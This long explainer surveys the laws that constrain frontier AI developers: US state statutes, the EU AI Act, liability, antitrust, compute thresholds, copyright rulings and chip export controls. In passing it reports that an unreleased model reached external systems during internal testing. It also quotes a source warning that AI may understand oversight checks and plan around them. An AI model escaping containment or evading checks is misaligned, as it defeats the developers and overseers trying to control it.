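# Legal regimes that constrain frontier AI development and deployment

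## How law limits what an AI developer may do

Frontier AI regulation governs companies at the leading edge of artificial intelligence. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union has one statute for all its member states, the AI Act. In the United States, Congress has passed no statute dedicated to frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have written their own. Older laws on injuries, contracts, exports and competition apply to AI companies as they do to any other business.

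Political support for such rules has risen and fallen. In 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, advocated licensing for powerful models, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework*. President Donald Trump's second administration turned toward deregulation and opposed state efforts to regulate AI. Its stance softened somewhat after April 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release.

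### The life of a model

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they run vast amounts of text, code and images through a neural network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In post-training, they refine the model for particular tasks and kinds of behavior, often by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and strengthens the behavior that scored well. Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, so a rule that covered only pretraining would miss a growing share of what makes a model capable.

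Law could regulate a training run before it begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a gradual path in which companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually wait for approval, as rocket launch companies already do. Some developers have paused or delayed training voluntarily. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment (how well a model's behavior matches its developer's intentions), as Lotz reported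 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

Developers test a model both during and after training. They give it dangerous tasks under controlled conditions to see, for instance, whether it can break into a computer network. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists other evidence used in a risk assessment, including outside research, expert advice, experience with models already on the market and investigations of serious incidents. A rule can require these tests or require that an outsider conduct them.

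Developers usually use a model internally before releasing it to the public, increasingly to speed up AI research. Internal use can expose failures that existing evaluations missed. OpenAI saw such failures while a limited internal group was using a model built for long tasks, and it suspended access, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Whether the law covers internal use often depends on what "deploy" means. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the word could cover more than public or commercial release. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is so unclear that a working internal system could escape every obligation. To fill this gap, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*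 (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers report what internally deployed models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them.

A developer can release a model in two main ways. With an online service, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and customers send requests to them. The developer can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model quickly. It can also begin with a few selected users, which the industry calls staged release. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them privately and retrain them, sometimes removing the safeguards. The developer cannot recall those copies, even if ordered to, so a rule meant to keep an open-weight model from certain users has to take effect before publication.

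Withdrawal is therefore a practical remedy only for online services, where a company can switch a model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Legislators have hesitated to write shutdown duties into law. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a "kill switch" provision for models that exceeded certain risk thresholds. CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Developers spread safeguards across training, release and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Rules can also apply at several stages.

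### Four kinds of legal limit

A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish or report information. The developer writes a safety framework describing how it identifies, tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, and it notifies officials of serious incidents. It does not have to convince anyone that the model is safe before releasing it. Officials who suspect a violation must show that a document was missing, late or false, or, where the statute allows, that the company departed from its own framework. The usual penalty is a fine. CSIS compared nine state, European and voluntary schemes and found the same core elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication (often in redacted form), risk assessment and risk mitigation.

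Readers of a developer's safety framework may have no way to check it, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, favors a "trust but verify" approach. It also acknowledges that companies may challenge mandatory disclosure under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it.

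Requiring permission in advance puts the burden of proof on the developer. The company must submit evidence that its product is safe enough and wait for approval. Going ahead without approval is a violation even if nobody is harmed, and the authority can order the product off the market or seek penalties. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers three American models: the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration for medicines and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactors. The aviation agency approves a design first and then separately approves the manufacture of copies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for outside supervision of AI laboratories, warns that every such analogy fails at some point, because frontier AI develops faster, crosses borders and may be able to understand a check and plan around it.

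Liability law makes a developer pay damages after harm has occurred. It requires no filing or approval beforehand, and courts become involved only after someone is injured and sues. Under negligence, the injured person must generally prove that the developer owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the injury. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove a lack of care, but must still prove the injury and its cause, and in product cases usually a defect. The prospect of paying damages should make companies careful, but that incentive weakens once the possible damage exceeds the company's total assets.

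Competition law, or antitrust law in the United States, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and bars dominant firms from entrenching themselves by unfairly excluding rivals. Companies can do most things without advance clearance, but large mergers are the main exception. To enforce the law, a public authority, or a competitor or customer that has lost money, must bring a case and prove the violation. Remedies include fines, orders to change conduct and, for private plaintiffs who win in the United States, three times their loss. These rules affect AI safety because an agreement between two labs to train more slowly is also an agreement between competitors to limit what they supply.

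### Who can enforce a rule and who can revoke it

A requirement to let outsiders test a model could appear in any of five instruments, and its force would differ in each.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The agency or attorney general that it names; private plaintiffs where it allows them to sue | The legislature; a court can strike it down, and federal law can displace a state's statute |
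| Executive order | The president, over federal agencies; agencies, over outsiders, only where a legal power supports it | The same president or a later one; Congress, where the order uses power that Congress delegated |
| Agency directive | The agency, under the statute that it invokes | The agency; a court, if the directive exceeds the statute |
| Contract term | The other party, in court | The parties together, or one party where the contract lets it withdraw |
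| Voluntary commitment | Nobody directly | The company that made it |

An executive order must draw its power from either the Constitution or a delegation from Congress, according to *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress (Richards, 2021). Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires very little of companies. It directs agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that declines does not violate the order. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under another, the order creates no right that a person could enforce against the government.

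A directive can bind a single company immediately. The Commerce Department's letter of June 12, 2026, led Anthropic to withdraw its two models. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress no such review was needed. The department ended the directive 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. By then a customer had sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, as the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

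Contracts bind only those who sign them. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make outside supervision a condition of doing business with a laboratory, but concedes that a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. It concludes that contracts can build expertise while legislators write a statute. A powerful customer may also be able to put pressure on a laboratory outside the contract. When Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

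The most prominent voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

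A developer's voluntary commitments can become legally binding. California, for example, can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework. Companies therefore have a reason to separate what the law requires from what they do by choice. OpenAI (2026) uses one document to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU, while its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go further.

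### The case for limits and the case for restraint

Advocates of regulation begin with harm to people outside the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but can kill many people if companies design or operate them poorly. Amodei considers cyberattacks a present danger, thinks biological risks may soon follow, and wants the government to be able to block the release of a model that fails safety tests.

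Secrecy is another reason to regulate internal AI systems. When a public product misbehaves, people notice and the company often improves it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that internal systems face no such scrutiny, even though developers use them to build the next generation and so decide in private what the public will get and when. This supports disclosure more than licensing, because reporting alone would remove much of the secrecy.

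Competition can also keep developers from slowing down. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that society may need the option to buy time, while each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the problem with a standard model from game theory, in which two laboratories can each slow down or race. A laboratory that races captures the market if its rival slows down and avoids losing it if its rival races, so each races even if both would prefer that both slow down. A binding rule can change that result if it covers every serious competitor. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that market forces also encourage responsible practices, because these attract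 recruits and rivals then copy them. But the essay still calls for legislation, which suggests limited confidence in imitation alone.

People who urge restraint in regulating AI doubt that legislators know enough to write good rules. Amodei acknowledges their concern that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until they are hard to manage. For that reason, Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. A commentary in Lawfare adds that many bills treat AI as a static technology, so their definitions may not fit future models. But by the time legislators are certain of the effects, control may be difficult.

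Others worry that regulation will slow innovation. In his June order, Trump attributes American leadership in AI partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, takes this objection seriously but argues that requirements scaled to computing power need not stifle innovation. That argument is more convincing for disclosure, which costs little compared with a frontier training budget, than for approvals that could delay a product for months.

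Some critics suspect that the regulated companies want the rules because they hinder smaller competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Anthropic can afford the staff to comply with complex rules but a ten-person start-up cannot, so rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size become barriers to entry. Exempting small firms through thresholds for computing power or revenue partly addresses this concern, but any company that grows large enough to challenge the leaders must still pay for compliance.

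Both camps worry about foreign rivals. The Trump administration wants the United States to prevail over China and treats burdensome rules as an obstacle. Amodei also rejects a halt, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and proposes coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. This worry counts most against rules that delay training and very little against requiring developers to publish a safety framework.

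### An invented developer

An invented company shows how these limits combine. It has annual revenue of $2 billion, and $4 billion over three years. In the same three years it spent $6 billion on AI, and it holds $20 billion of assets. Training its newest model took 1.1 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, just over the 10^26 line at which several state laws begin to apply. The company wants to offer the model online in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Its revenue and computing power help to determine which statutes cover it, and its assets set a rough ceiling on the damages it could pay. It will face these questions, roughly in this order:

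1. Which laws cover the company and this model?
2. May it use the training data it has gathered, and can it lawfully obtain the chips it needs?
3. What must it publish, and which incidents must it report to the states?
4. What does the EU AI Act add, and how should the company answer an investigation?
5. Should it show the model to the US government before release, and what follows if it declines?
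6. How would a federal statute change its duties, and would the state laws survive?
7. What more would it have to do to enter China, South Korea or the United Kingdom?
8. When should it release the model, and to whom first?
9. Which product features should it add, limit or withhold?
10. If the model contributes to an injury, who can sue and what must they prove?
11. May it agree with its rivals on safety measures or on a slower pace?

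## Working out which laws cover a model

Whether a frontier AI law covers a model depends on how much computing power went into training it, how large the company is, where the company develops or offers the model, and whether an exemption applies. A lawyer would check computing power first because that test rules out almost every model.

### Counting the training compute

Compute thresholds count arithmetic operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Developers usually estimate the number with a formula:

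training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and these are the active parameters. For each token, the computer multiplies every active weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per weight. It then works backward through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out smaller computations, such as those that relate distant parts of a long text to each other.

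The hypothetical developer's model has 10^12 active parameters and was pretrained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model generated 2.5 × 10^12 tokens of attempts and learned from them. Generating takes about two operations per parameter per token and learning takes six, so this stage added 2 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

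The reinforcement learning counts toward the total, which under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York and Illinois use the same words. The three statutes do not mention abandoned training runs or training text generated by another model. With a margin of only 10 percent, the company would be wise to assume that the state laws cover it. The European Commission (2025) attached an annex on counting training compute to its guidelines for general-purpose models.

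A company may also have been covered earlier than it expected. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use enough computing power to cross the threshold. If it planned from the outset to do the reinforcement learning that takes the model over the threshold, it became a frontier developer on the first day of pretraining.

To fall under the state laws, a model must have broad training data, general output and many possible uses, as well as enough computing power. A huge model that only predicted the weather would not be covered. The European Commission similarly looks for more than 10^23 operations and an ability to generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the trade site PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines give a model that can only transcribe speech as an example of one that is not general-purpose.

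The EU AI Act's higher threshold is 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider (the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that this standard gives the Commission broad leeway.

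By the formula, training a smaller model with 3 × 10^11 active parameters on 10^13 tokens would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but less than a fifth of the states' threshold. Its developer would have the extra EU duties however small its revenue, but would have no duties under the three state laws if this were its largest model.

### Company size, place and exemptions

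All three states place most of the duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The invented company, with $2 billion, qualifies. The states also count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with few sales is therefore large if a big technology company controls it. A minority investor's revenue does not count unless its stake gives it control.

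The first version of New York's RAISE Act, from December 2025, classed a company as large once it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to a summary on Mondaq. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Cooley reported in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement uses California's revenue test instead of spending, which narrows the group of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on training but sold nothing would no longer count as large.

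The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, measures both revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, and that the House referred it to two committees. The invented company would be large but not very large, because its $4 billion of revenue and $6 billion of AI spending are both below the upper tier. The drafting is rough in places. The July text prints the compute threshold as "10✖26", evidently meaning 10^26, and its definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary, which, read literally, excludes a direct parent company.

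| Law | Training operations | Company size | Status | Invented developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, presumption of systemic risk; the Commission can designate other models | No test | Enforceable since August 2026 | Covered |
| California | Above 10^26 | Large: revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | In force since January 2026 | Covered, large |
| New York | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Covered, large |
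| Illinois | Above 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety framework due from 2028 | Covered, large |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Proposed | Would qualify |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Proposed | Would not qualify |

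A company that sells online can rarely avoid these laws by being located elsewhere. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the state's law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses similar wording for a disclosure statement that large developers must file. California's statute has no territorial clause. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, reads all three as applying to any developer whose models people in those states can use. A developer that turned away New York customers would escape New York's law only if it also kept training and internal use out of the state. The EU AI Act also applies to foreign companies that put models on the EU market.

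The exemptions are narrow, and none of them helps a company selling a commercial model. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state while they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. California and Illinois have no equivalent, though California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU exempts some research.

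### Fine-tuned, distilled, open-weight and internal models

Suppose the invented company published its weights, and a medical software firm retrained the model on hospital notes using 10^22 operations. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the firm would become a provider only if its changes used more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, thousands of times what the firm used. Technology's Legal Edge describes the one-third rule as a presumption within a case-by-case test, so a smaller change that greatly increased the risk might still count. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission's AI Office will enforce the Act based on them, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

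The state laws are less clear about the medical firm. Their definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for the original training run as well as for later modifications, so the retrained model still exceeds 10^26 operations. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power, wording that excludes the firm. Illinois omits that requirement, so there is a stronger argument that the firm is covered there, although it would be odd to treat a firm that did so little of the training as the developer of a frontier model.

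Companies might also divide one large training run among themselves. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes treating several legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer. New York and Illinois reach a similar result by defining a "person" to include a group acting in concert.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large one, is harder to deal with. The student can gain much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Training a student with 5 × 10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens takes only 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold in the table. New York's first RAISE Act covered distilled models whose computing cost exceeded $5 million, but the version that replaced it has no such rule. In the EU, the Commission could still designate the student based on its capabilities.

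Releasing a model's weights openly does not exempt it from the state laws, because making a model available for "use, modification, copying" counts as deploying it. CADE notes that the EU exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights of an existing model could itself require a new risk assessment.

In the three states, a model that a company uses only internally also counts, because training it makes the company a frontier developer even if it never releases the model. Large developers there must also send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, the duty to publish a report on a particular model begins only when the developer deploys it. The EU's rules depend more on when a model reaches the market, so it is harder to tell whether they cover purely internal models.

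### Compute as a proxy for danger

Legislators use computing power as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because they can measure it and because it has tracked those abilities fairly well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, so regulators can see who is attempting them, and that scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance, let regulators roughly predict what a run will produce. The high cost of these runs also confines the rules to a few wealthy companies. A developer can work out before training whether it will cross the legal threshold, which it could not do if the threshold depended on testing the finished model.

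The connection between computing power and ability weakens as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A developer could then reproduce today's most dangerous model while staying well below the state threshold.

Growing budgets also push ordinary models over the compute thresholds. Crowell & Moring writes that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The research group Epoch AI bases such projections on trends in investment and in how training compute clusters near the frontier, and its three scenarios show how uncertain the counts are. Europe has met this problem sooner because its threshold is lower. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi,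 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many harmless models while missing efficient dangerous ones.

Another gap is that none of these thresholds counts the computing power a model uses at run time, even though a model can often do better by working longer on each question. Within limits, using 100 to 1,000 times more computing power on each answer can make up for about 100 times less in training, so a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^26. Running it this way for millions of customers would be very expensive, but someone planning a cyberattack may need only a few good answers.

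Testing for capability directly would identify capable models that were trained with relatively little compute. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton accepts training compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions that change over time and focus on capability. However, tests can only happen after some training, which is too late to decide whether the developer should have guarded the weights from the start. Results also depend on the testers' skill, and a company that would face new duties after a bad result has a reason to test less thoroughly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses definitions based on technical inputs, capability measures and the setting in which a model is deployed. It makes sense to combine them. Training compute could determine which developers must test, and the results could determine what else they must do.

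The EU comes closest to this combination, because the Commission can designate models below its compute threshold. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports, based on an internal document, that the Commission made work on the designation criteria a low priority for 2026. A review of the compute threshold stayed on the priority list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The US government's voluntary review program also selects models by capability, using a classified test of cyber skills.

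A law could instead apply to a company and everything it builds. Suppose the invented developer's next model matched the current one but needed only 6 × 10^25 operations. The company would remain a frontier developer in California because of its earlier model, but the new model would not be a frontier model, so the company could release it without a transparency report. A rule based on the company's AI spending would cover both models, including during internal use. However, it would not cover a small company with a dangerous model, and a rule based on revenue would also exclude a well-funded laboratory that has no products. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act use company size only to sort developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so they also have the weaknesses of that threshold.

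Coverage therefore depends heavily on who can change the thresholds. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the state's definitions, but it cannot change them itself. It must favor simple tests that outsiders can verify and developers can apply before training. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with the department's annual advice, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but not lower them. The official could exempt ordinary models as computing became cheaper, but could not extend the law to a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

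## Obtaining training data and chips lawfully

Copyright law and export controls apply before training starts, and neither depends on the size of the developer or the model. Copyright limits which books, articles and other works a developer may copy into its training data. Export controls limit where advanced chips may go and who may use them, so they matter to an American developer mainly when it builds or rents data centers abroad.

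### Fair use and the two California rulings

A developer copies a work when it downloads or scans it, and again when it feeds the text through the model. In the United States, copying without permission infringes copyright unless a defense applies, and AI companies rely on fair use. The Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
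2. The nature of the work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the copier took.
4. The effect on the market for the work.

The copier has to prove the defense, and courts rule only after the copying. A developer therefore has to choose its training data without knowing for certain whether the choice is lawful.

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco applied the fair use test to large language models. Both found that training was fair use on the facts before them, but they disagreed about market harm. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' worry about competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison, because a model can flood the market with competing books at almost no cost. Chhabria thought this would often make unlicensed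 training unlawful, but Meta won because the 13 authors who sued offered almost no evidence of such harm. The ruling affected only their claims.

The judges also disagreed about how to treat pirated copies. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads from pirate libraries by their purpose, which was training, while Alsup considered Anthropic's acquisition of books separately from its training. Under his ruling, Anthropic could lawfully buy print books, scan them and train on them, but it could not build a permanent library from pirated copies of books it could have bought, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

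### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, so damages for the 482,460 works on the eventual settlement list could have totaled about $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. By then, authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the works, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

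Anthropic's copyright settlement releases it only from claims over its past acquisition and copying of listed works, through August 25, 2025, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. Authors can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic does later. The company must destroy the pirated files but can keep its models. It told the court that the files, which came from two pirate libraries, were not in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The settlement sets no precedent for other AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*.

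So far, American copyright law has made piracy expensive but has done little to stop training. Anthropic could afford the settlement. When it announced a $13 billion funding round in September 2025, it put its annualized revenue at more than $5 billion, so the settlement came to less than 30 percent of that figure. It is paying in four instalments that end in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. The invented developer would find the same amount harder to pay, because it equals three-quarters of its annual revenue and a quarter of its AI spending over three years. Buying 482,460 books at an assumed $30 each would cost about $14.5 million before scanning, or 1 percent of the settlement.

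### The ROSS decision and the cases still open

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the AI company, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court decisions. The headnotes were written by editors at Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. In February 2025, a trial judge had found that ROSS infringed 2,243 of them, the ABA Journal reported. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the judge thought that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough to count against ROSS, even if Thomson Reuters had never trained a tool of its own.

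According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the judgment on September 29, 2026, and called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case". Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's handling of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

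The decision's reach is limited. ROSS was building a direct competitor to Westlaw, and its tool found existing court opinions instead of writing new text. The appeals court distinguished the tool from generative AI. Its rulings bind federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California or New York, where most of the large AI cases are. The two California rulings come from trial courts, so they don't bind other judges.

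The most important undecided case combines suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft in a federal court in New York. It was still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The New York Times alleges that ChatGPT reproduced its articles almost word for word, so the case could settle questions about a model's output as well as its training.

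### The EU's opt-out

The EU leaves less to judges. Its 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. For online material, the owner has to opt out in a form that software can read, such as an instruction to web crawlers. After an opt-out, a commercial developer needs a license and cannot argue, as it could in the United States, that its use was transformative. Research organizations have a separate exception that owners cannot opt out of.

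The EU system gives a developer more certainty, but copyright owners must opt out before a crawler reaches their work. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for detecting and respecting opt-outs, and one of its recitals extends this to models trained outside the EU. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding on their own, so a company that trained in the United States might contest the point. A developer would be safer to filter out works whose owners have opted out before training, since removing a work's influence from a finished model is very difficult. It should also keep records of where it got each collection of works, because neither the EU exception nor Alsup's ruling protects a library of pirated books.

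### How the United States licenses chip exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export licensing system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The hypothetical developer needs no export license for chips it buys and uses in the United States. For a shipment abroad, the exporter checks how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will use it and where the user's parent company is headquartered. If the rules require a license, the bureau reviews the application under a stated policy. That policy may be a presumption of denial, which means the application will almost certainly fail, or case-by-case review, which leaves the decision to officials. The current controls began with a rule of October 7, 2022, which the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised.

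The main measure of a chip's power is its total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The newer B200 scores about 36,000. The relevant threshold for chip exports to China is currently 21,000.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

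In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries. Under the rule, eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps, which they could raise through security commitments or an agreement with the US government. Countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy advanced chips. Companies from allied countries could build above the caps in other countries only if they kept 75 percent of their computing power in the allied group.

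The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also placed the first export controls on model weights. The controls covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and exempted open-weight models. The invented developer's model would have been just above that threshold. The company could not have sent the weights to China. In Poland, an EU member in the middle tier, it could have stored them only in a data center that met strict security standards. Polish customers could still have used the model online, because online use does not transfer the weights.

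Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and a threat to American innovation. Seven Republican senators had warned that capped countries would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes. The rule's controls on model weights ended too, although the department later used its licensing power to restrict access to two finished Anthropic models, as Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

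### Sales to China in late 2026

The Trump administration first loosened the controls on China. On January 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An exporter must certify that American customers will face no delays and that its shipments to China will not exceed half of its US shipments of the same product. The buyer must screen its remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. Routing the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

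Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on November 17 without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the Chinese government had also been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy domestic chips. The license policy still permits sales, but neither Nvidia nor the Chinese government now seems eager for them.

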